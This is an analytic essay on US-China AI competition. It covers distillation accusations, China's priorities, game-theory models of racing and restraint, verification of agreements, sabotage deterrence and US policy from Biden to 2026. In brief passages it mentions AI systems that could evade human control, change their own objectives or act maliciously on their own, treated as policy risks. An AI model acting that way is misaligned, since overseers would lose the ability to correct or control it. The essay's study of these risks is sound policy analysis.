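On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency formally accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop quoted the agencies as saying that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* noted that they accepted distillation as a legitimate technique but objected to coordinated extraction, misused accounts and the use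 of proxies to get around the American companies' restrictions.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation was common practice, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington was protecting a monopoly of computing power. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" against any sanctions. The ministry mostly defended the technique, which the American agencies had not attacked, and did not answer the charge about accounts and proxies. On the same day, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China's AI was the result of "high-level technological self-reliance", according to Chan Ho-him's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The two replies are hard to reconcile, because a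 company that learns from an American model's outputs is relying on that model.

The agencies' complaint raises real concerns about security and property, but it appeared sixteen days before Xi's state visit and four days before the head of one of the copied companies asked for a crackdown. People in Beijing who already saw safety as a cover for containment had little reason to change their minds. In *AI Competition Is Becoming a Competition Over Governance*, Zhang (2026) interpreted the disputes over distillation and model access as signs of a new phase in which the two governments compete over the rules as well as the technology.

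### Superintelligence or wide use?

The case for America to race towards superintelligence is much stronger if China's leaders are racing too. Their public plans mostly set other goals. In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials. He called for self-reliance, a nationwide effort on chips and basic software, and an emphasis on applications. The published summary does not mention artificial general intelligence. That August the State Council issued guidelines for the AI Plus programme, which set targets for new kinds of AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The party's proposals for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) included seizing "the commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications.

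In November 2026, Xi was still measuring success by how widely innovations were used. He told business leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that Chinese innovations had "empowered hundreds of trades and industries and reached millions of households" (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). At the China Development Forum (2026) in March, Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, had urged a move away from "AGI anxiety" and towards people and machines developing together.

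Some Chinese company leaders do have larger ambitions. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the final aim was superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks much less about AGI than its American counterpart and competes in other ways. American companies also spend far more. Brookings puts the announced AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026.

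China analysts disagree about this. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the notion of a shared race to AGI powerful but misleading, and contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Eric Schmidt, who warned in 2017 that China would soon dominate AI, has partly moved towards this view. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, he and Selina Xu now argue that AGI distracts American companies while China concentrates on near-term uses.

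ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* set out the dispute as a dialogue between a "Believer" in a Chinese race to AGI and a "Skeptic". Believers can point out that the Politburo told officials at a meeting in April 2023 to take 通用人工智能 seriously. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI but can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would make the instruction much less dramatic. Believers can also point out that Xi invited Liang and other entrepreneurs to a televised meeting in February 2025. Sceptics answer that Xi has praised the crash programme that gave China its atomic bomb and first satellite, but has not started a similar one for AGI.

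It is unclear whether China concentrates on applications by choice. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes the focus on cheap, widely used open models largely to American export controls. In that case, China might join the race to AGI if it had plenty of chips. American Affairs suggests instead that Beijing has a sincere strategy and a different idea of what winning means. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, which suggests that the focus is at least partly a choice. The order fits a fear of dependence on American suppliers, and a government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken every chip it could get.

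Countries can also race to get their AI widely used. Di Dongsheng, a scholar at Renmin University who often talks with officials, wants Chinese companies to gain market share in third countries, at a loss if necessary. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di names his plan after Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. The plan is close to what the House chairmen fear.

Judging by the public record, the leadership's main aim seems to be for AI to be widely used, while AGI seems to be the aim of a few companies that the leadership tolerates and sometimes applauds. That could change quickly if American laboratories showed that AI could largely automate its own improvement. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* found Chinese interest in that route but judged that China was "not close" to starting it. The difference between seeking wide use and seeking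 AGI also matters less for catastrophic risk than for the race, since Zhipu's models became good at hacking without anyone in Beijing having to aim for superintelligence.

### Reactions to the calls for a slowdown

In a short response to Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Guo did not say whether China would join a slowdown on fair terms, or whether AI might escape control. At about the same time, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. So the government was willing to discuss the dangers of AI, but not as Amodei had framed them.

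State media were less restrained. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) accused the companies of wanting to keep their dominance, and noted that they were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026) quoted Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, as saying that "no company will actually slow down," and argued that Amodei and the officials who opposed him both wanted to contain China.

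Ma's prediction has not held up well, because Anthropic and OpenAI have gone beyond talk and modestly slowed their work. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost".

Chinese experts still weren't persuaded to slow frontier research. On 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong that Tsinghua University co-hosted, Gao Wen said that "Development is paramount". Gao directs a large state laboratory and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he opposed restrictions imposed "because of one concern or another", but allowed an exception for systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own objectives. That exception covers much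 of what people fear about a loss of control, and a regulator who took it seriously might have to stop a good deal of frontier research. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought that evidence and markets should set the pace, and he wanted safety rules like those of civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the discussion, was more worried and warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set.

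Americans who say that China will never slow down will probably quote Gao, but he is an adviser who was turning down a request from two American chief executives. Nobody had asked him about an agreement between governments that would bind both sides.

### The two arguments compared

Both governments believe that AI will bring power, but the American argument depends on the leader gaining a decisive advantage. The Chinese argument is harder to refute by doubting superintelligence, because it holds even if AI is no more transformative than the steam engine. China suffered badly from industrializing late. But its argument doesn't require it to be first, only to stay close enough that others can't coerce it.

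Each side also expects the other to keep going. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's commerce ministry, told the Global Times that Americans expect other countries to treat the United States as it would treat them. Ma made much the same assumption about American companies.

The two governments differ most in how openly they weigh the danger of a rival's lead against the risks of AI. Bessent says outright that a Chinese lead is the bigger danger. Chinese officials rarely make the comparison in public, because their doctrine holds that development and security support each other. An expert cited in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reversed the American ranking, arguing that no winner can escape the risks of AI, so the only way forward is to cooperate. The argument is a good one, but it also serves China's interests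 as the country in second place.

### What being behind does to the incentive

Whether a pause helps the country that is behind depends on what stops and when. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and both countries advance at the same speed whenever they are working.

| Form of slowdown | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the United States pauses, for six weeks | About five and a half months |
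| Both countries stop for a year | Seven months |
| Both may go up to today's American level, and no further | None, once China has had seven months to catch up |
| Tighter controls slow China first, then both stop | More than seven months |

A pause by the United States alone would help China, as American officials fear. A joint stop would keep China in second place, while a shared ceiling would let it catch up. The prediction that "China would not slow down" is therefore too crude, because China's government could sensibly refuse a stop but accept a ceiling.

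The real calculation would be more complicated. If Chinese developers depend on American models as heavily as the American agencies claim, an American pause would also slow China, and the gap would close by less than six weeks. A joint pause in training would give Chinese chipmakers time to improve, which might matter more to Beijing than a few months of model development. And if China's leaders care mainly about wide use of AI, a limit on frontier models would be a fairly small setback for them, because Chinese factories and hospitals could go on adopting existing models.

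Amodei's September proposal matches the last row of the table, which is the worst for China. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, told the Associated Press that there was an obvious question from Beijing's perspective: if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

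## Does the race argument hold up as strategy?

The four premises of the American argument justify racing only if racing is the best response to whatever China does. Game theorists have modeled this problem since at least 2013, mostly with companies or research teams as the players. Their models help identify which disagreements affect whether racing is the best response, but they can't predict what China will do.

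### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four steps:

1. Each team gets a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team can't change it.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Precautions slow a team down, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer of them.
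4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe, working AI as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. They left out enmity above 1, which would describe people who prefer a disaster to the other side's victory.

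They then looked for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. The result depends on how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, which *µ* measures. If *µ* is close to zero, all the teams are about equally skilled, the boldest one wins, and nobody takes any precautions. The result also depends on what the teams know. With *µ* at 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

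| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity and fewer teams make the race safer. More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks with safety, while a team that doesn't know its strength has to choose one level of safety that will do whether it is weak or strong.

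When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its level of safety on the size of its lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's, and this stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety has dropped to Δ/*e*, where *e* is enmity. So a leader that is 0.3 ahead, with enmity at 1, chooses a safety of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles its safety to 0.6. But when *µ* and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

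The United States and China are closest to the case in which everyone's capability is public, because outside testers publish scores for both countries' AI models. Opponents of racing can cite the race model's result that less hostility would make the leader more careful. But supporters of export controls can cite the same formula, because a bigger lead also makes the leader more careful.

The model greatly simplifies the race. The teams choose once, at the same time, and can't stop, talk or make an agreement. Luck determines their capability, so no team can build a lead by investing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, objects that the model doesn't explain why anyone invests in the race.

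The finding about knowledge changes when the players can stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies deciding when to stop developing a technology that could destroy them both. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. If the news arrives slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain.

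The two models give different results because they deal with different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and can respond only by cutting more or fewer corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn whether a rival has stopped, which usually helps. But when the companies trust each other only moderately, getting this news somewhat faster can make things worse, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. When they trust each other very little, they race to disaster however good the information is.

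### How bad would losing be?

The worked example below uses invented numbers and looks at the choice only from the American side. An American victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a Chinese victory is worth *v*, which is the same as 1 − *e* in the older model. The value of each outcome to America is:

(1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance of American victory + chance of Chinese victory × *v*)

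Both chances of victory apply only if no catastrophe occurs, and they add up to 1. For example, if both countries race and *v* is 0.5, the value is 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of American victory if there is none | Value at *v* = 0.5 | Value at *v* = 0.7 | Value at *v* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.752 | 0.768 |
| America alone slows | 10% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.738 | 0.792 |
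| Both slow | 5% | 80% | 0.855 | 0.893 | 0.912 |
| China alone slows | 10% | 95% | 0.8775 | 0.8865 | 0.891 |

At *v* = 0.5, America does better by racing, whatever China does, even though it would rather both countries slowed than both raced. If China sees its own choice the same way, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

At *v* = 0.7, America does better by racing if China races and by slowing if China slows. If China's preferences are similar, the two countries are in an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained. An American president would then need to be about 68% sure that China would slow before it made sense to slow too.

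At *v* = 0.8, America should slow down even if China doesn't.

The changeovers come at about 0.66 and 0.74. Two advisers could agree on every probability in the table and still give opposite advice if one thinks a Chinese victory would be 35% worse than an American one and the other thinks it would be 25% worse. The advice therefore depends heavily on what "losing" means. Chinese companies selling most of the world's AI services and permanent Chinese rule over Americans would both be losses for America, but with very different values of *v*. Politicians who talk about winning the race seldom say which they have in mind. The premise that AI brings decisive power also matters, because if it is false, *v* is probably close to 1.

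The chance of catastrophe can also change the answer. When *v* is 0.5 and China races, America would do equally well by racing or slowing if the chance of catastrophe with both countries racing were 30% rather than 20%. Above 30%, it would do better to slow.

If America keeps its 80% chance of victory when both countries slow down, a joint slowdown is better than a joint race at every value of *v*, including zero. Suppose instead that the two countries agreed on a shared ceiling, China caught up, and America's chance fell to 50%. That agreement would be worth 0.7125 to America at *v* = 0.5, slightly less than racing, and 0.8075 at *v* = 0.7, more than racing. Americans who dislike a slowdown might therefore accept a joint stop but reject a shared ceiling.

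### When restraint can last

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar division with algebra. In their model, the country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is below one half. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If that gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the outcome is stable whether both countries hold back or both accelerate. With *x* at 0.2 and a gap of 10 between *A* and *B*, mutual restraint is stable when *c* is above 3.

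In this model, a country never benefits from slowing down alone, because if either country rushes, both suffer the full harm. In the worked example, however, America halves the chance of catastrophe by slowing alone. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whose systems are dangerous. While American companies build the most capable systems, an American slowdown probably delays the most dangerous ones, but that benefit would shrink as China caught up.

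Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the two countries choose repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI. In this version, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI seems far away, because a country that breaks the arrangement then gives up more years of its ordinary benefits. An agreement would therefore get harder to keep as AGI got closer, when it was needed most, which is a problem for anyone hoping to wait.

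In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh, who also wrote *Racing to Ruin*, present a second model, in which growing danger has the opposite effect and encourages restraint. Two companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, either racing or restraint can happen at intermediate levels, and only restraint remains when the danger is high. Faster safety research and more patient companies both favour restraint.

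In this model, even under restraint, the company that is behind keeps going at full speed until it catches up, while the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety and then pauses. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, we can't tell from China's development while it is behind whether it would stop after catching up. This weakens the premise that China will never slow down, but it won't reassure Americans who want to stay ahead.

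All these models assume that players work out what is good for them and do it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of ordinary people in a simplified race, where they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came partly from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just from an appetite for risk. This gives some reason to doubt that leaders would stop racing as soon as it was no longer in their interest, though the participants weren't governments and the danger fell only on the player who took the risk.

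### The case against race talk

Academic criticism of race talk began soon after China published its 2017 plan. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the dangers of both describing AI as a race and racing. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that the risk of conflict would grow. They wanted researchers to help describe AI in ways that encouraged collaboration.

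Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the article in The Wire China that called the notion of a shared race to AGI misleading, examined the rhetoric and reality of the AI race in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also fears that the story could become self-fulfilling. Chinese leaders who keep hearing that America is racing to dominate them may decide that they have to race, and Americans will then say they were right all along.

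Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, includes a story that supports his argument. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The article also has some evidence of harm in China. At a Shanghai event in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening of America's AI Action Plan, which spoke of a race for global dominance, had made things difficult for Chinese advocates of guardrails.

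That complaint comes from only one person, and according to the article, some people who warn about China have legitimate concerns. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on catastrophic risk. So both critics and promoters of the race story have backers with their own views.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, China's choice depends partly on America's, which weakens the premise that China will keep going whatever America does. One of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objections to racing is that it makes the opponent more likely to race too. But evidence that China isn't racing for AGI now is not evidence that it would accept a limit. How much politicians' talk about China matters also depends on the payoffs. At *v* = 0.5 in the worked example, America would race even if every politician spoke warmly of China. At *v* = 0.7, a few hostile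 speeches could push a president's confidence in Chinese restraint below 68% and change the decision.

The US government hasn't always acted as if it believed that a few months' lead in AI would decide the world's future. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that held this belief would presumably not let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up.

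Other critics dispute that there is anything to win. In Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson argue that a race needs a finish line and that competition in AI has none. They also say that rivals quickly copy and distil knowledge about AI. If they are right, a leader would have to stay ahead indefinitely while rivals kept copying its discoveries, which makes decisive power less likely. People who expect AI to take over AI research can reply that reaching that point would be close enough to a finish line.

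Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that AI companies are clearly racing, but that this doesn't show that going fast serves even their own interests. Similarly, the fact that two countries are racing is weak evidence that either government has worked out whether it should.

### A lead that buys time

The best reply to these critics is Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead leaves time for safety. He wanted America to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, for instance by doing extra work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) when AI began to improve itself rapidly. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* supports him, because in it the leader's safety rises with its lead. If he is right, racing now may lower the total risk, which would strengthen the premise that a Chinese lead is worse than the dangers of American haste.

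Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes too much. America would have to reach superintelligence without China attacking first to prevent it. It would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm China without suffering unbearable losses. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator at home. The plan also depends on the American government wanting to use its lead to make AI safer, and they don't think the Trump administration wants to.

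That last objection seems the most damaging. A lead helps with safety only if someone is willing to let it shrink, and officials who oppose every slowdown because China might catch up have ruled that out. On a small scale, Anthropic gave up some of its lead when it delayed training its next model by six weeks. Aschenbrenner's argument supports that kind of delay, and it supports widening the lead only for as long as Washington would allow more of them.

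### Could either side check the other?

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it would be "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". They were describing an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the others will, and Amodei was pointing to the usual reason that cooperation fails in such games.

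Even a sincere promise is hard to rely on if breaking it is easy to hide. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider companies whose newest systems stay secret for some time before release. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain restraint. In the worked example, if China promised to slow down but secretly raced, America's outcome at *v* = 0.5 would fall from 0.855 to 0.63, the worst in the column. An American who thinks China is likely to cheat has a good reason to refuse a deal.

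Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how governments could catch a cheat. Inspectors would have two jobs. They would need to check that large computing centres were doing what their owners had declared, and that there were no other large centres hidden somewhere. The working paper, which drew on 18 interviews with experts, describes six ways to collect the evidence:

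- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips have done
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, to check that declared work accounts for all the computing
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

Baker and colleagues think each of these six methods could eventually verify an agreement by itself, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all of them. The three that depend on people could start with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government could probably get around the three that depend on hardware until engineers have done much more research. One difficulty is that each country would have to trust chips and sensors that the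 other might have tampered with.

So a promise about AI can be partly verified, but not yet with great confidence. Whether partial checks are good enough depends again on *v*. In the worked example, a president who put *v* at 0.66 would need to be about 98% sure of Chinese restraint before slowing down, while one who put it at 0.73 would need to be only about 20% sure. A few well-placed spies might provide that lower level of confidence.

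The country that is behind may need stricter checks. Suppose America leads by seven months, both countries stop, and one of them cheats at full speed for three months before the other finds out. Cheating by China would cut America's lead to four months, while cheating by America would extend it to ten. In this example, America could withstand being cheated more easily than China could, although American officials usually talk about verification as protection against China.

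A second difficulty is deciding what to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrated on finding computers, checking that known ones weren't being used for a large training run, and confirming that safety test results were genuine. Ideally, a developer would have to show that its model was safe before going ahead. But AI safety was too poorly understood for inspectors to judge such a case, so the paper used the amount of computing in a training run as a stand-in. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that confirming compliance with a rule doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer.

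Counting chips may also work only for a time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes arguments that traditional arms control suits AGI badly for other reasons. One of its proposed alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

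Rendall and colleagues argue that joint research on AI safety could succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, because whoever builds superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to keep it safe. Such research needs much less verification than a limit. If Chinese researchers show American researchers a better way to control a model, the method still works even if China is cheating on something else.

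The research on verification mainly weakens the claim that an American slowdown would give China the lead. That claim holds if America slows alone, but not if China slows at the same time and America can tell. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows that cooperation might be unnecessary if strong export controls and very good security around model weights preserved the American lead. Those measures would address the risk from Chinese models, but American models could still go wrong.

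### Deterrence by sabotage

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". That March, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, warned against trying to win too completely and proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

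The idea comes from nuclear deterrence. Each country watches the other's most advanced AI projects. If one of them looks close to giving its owner a decisive advantage, the rival disables it, preferably with a cyberattack. Both governments know this, so neither makes an all-out attempt at superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not calling for attacks, but describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers and suggesting how to keep it stable. They fear that without such an arrangement, officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

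The worked example shows why the threat of sabotage is attractive. At *v* = 0.5, America gains by racing while China slows, because its own chance of victory rises to 95%. If the threat of Chinese sabotage kept that chance at 80%, racing would be worth 0.81 to America, less than the 0.855 it gets if both slow. America would then prefer to slow down as long as China did, without either government having to trust the other or sign anything. The calculation leaves out the chance that the sabotage starts a war.

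Critics doubt that the threat would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who titled their 2025 reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Rendall and colleagues think cyberattacks might fail to stop a project, leaving strikes on data centers in a nuclear-armed country as the alternative. They find it hard to imagine either government going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself very fast, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If so, the threat would become believable only in a crisis.

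Nuclear deterrence also has clearer signals, because a missile launch is a distinct event while AI progress is gradual. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles. One government could think it was doing ordinary research while its rival thought it had crossed the line.

If sabotage worked, it would undercut the premise that the leader in AI gains decisive power, since rivals could stop any country before it gained that power. Yet governments would carry out a threat of sabotage only if they believed the premise. They would also need to know where the other side's large data centers were and roughly what was running in them. Inspectors would need much the same information to verify a limit on both countries, and could collect it without any threat of sabotage.

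## How far has Washington acknowledged the risk?

On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris told an audience in London that people could use AI to make bioweapons that endangered millions of lives. She said such threats were often called existential "because, of course, they could endanger the very existence of humanity". She then said AI was already harming individuals, such as an old man who lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, so she was partly trying to turn attention away from extinction. But she had named the risk about as plainly as a government is likely to, which is the first degree of acknowledgement. Trump called the same fear a hoax less than three years later.

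### Catastrophe and rivalry in Biden's documents

Two days before Harris spoke, Biden had signed an executive order on AI. It required any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. No known model had used that much computing at the time. The order's definition of a dangerous model included, as examples, models that made it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabled powerful hacking, or permitted "the evasion of human control or oversight". The last example is loss of control, and the companies that had to report were mostly American. Biden had therefore reached the second degree, saying that one's own systems could cause a catastrophe.

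The Biden administration sacrificed little to reduce catastrophic AI risk. Companies had to do some paperwork, but none had to delay a model. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

The same order promised to keep the United States in the lead. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented computing power to train models that might help with hacking. Less than two weeks earlier, the department had tightened controls on chip exports to China.

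In 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The Bletchley Declaration placed no limits on its signatories, so signing it only acknowledged the risk. But it shows that neither the American nor the Chinese government then saw much harm in doing so in front of the other.

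Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 addressed both the dangers of AI and competition with other countries. He told the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests were to cover hacking, weapons, and whether a model could behave maliciously on its own or automate the building of other dangerous models. He also told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly, because otherwise the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors".

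Jake Sullivan argued that day that making AI safe would help America move faster, because officers won't use a system they don't trust. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said. His argument is close to the Chinese doctrine of coordinating development and security, and it has the same weakness.

### Revocation, Paris and a new name for the institute

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of other Biden measures. Three days later he signed a replacement. The new order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, but it contained nothing about catastrophic risk (Federal Register, 2025).

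On 11 February, at a successor to the Bletchley summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He allowed that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but he focused on the dangers of excessive regulation, censorship and authoritarian governments' use of AI. He also questioned whether the safety rules that large companies asked for would benefit the public or only the companies. Chinese commentators voiced much the same suspicion about Amodei in 2026.

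The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which about sixty countries signed, including China. This refusal is weaker evidence than Vance's speech, because a government that took catastrophic risk very seriously could also have refused. The statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security.

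In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". He left it with much the same job, testing models for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, and added the inspection of foreign models. The word "demonstrable" is an important restriction, because researchers can show today that a model helps with hacking, but a lasting loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

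### What the AI Action Plan concedes

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, officials wrote that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They wanted CAISI to test for these risks, and they wanted institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. A 2026 White House fact sheet on the administration's AI achievements, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the plan only as a call to remove "onerous regulations".

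The plan also described the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood", a point from which many people who fear a loss of control begin their argument. It proposed government research on understanding and controlling such systems, but for the practical reason that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

One passage acknowledges the risk to the second degree. Officials reasoned that because America leads, "the risks present in American frontier models" are probably a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. They admitted that American models are dangerous and, in the same sentence, treated that danger as intelligence about other countries. As under Biden, the same document covers both rivalry and risk. Rivalry is even the reason given for studying the risk.

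The plan required very little of the companies. Cooperation with CAISI was voluntary, and the research would cost the government money rather than time.

### The testing order of June 2026

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. California and New York were passing laws on frontier models while Washington had none, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

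The administration later changed its position on testing, at least in part. A law firm's commentary published by Mondaq (2026) called the change "a notable departure" for an administration that had consistently resisted anything that might slow AI, and attributed it to the abilities of new frontier models. In the spring, some officials compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs for sale. But Tech Policy Press found that both the May draft of the order and the final version expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

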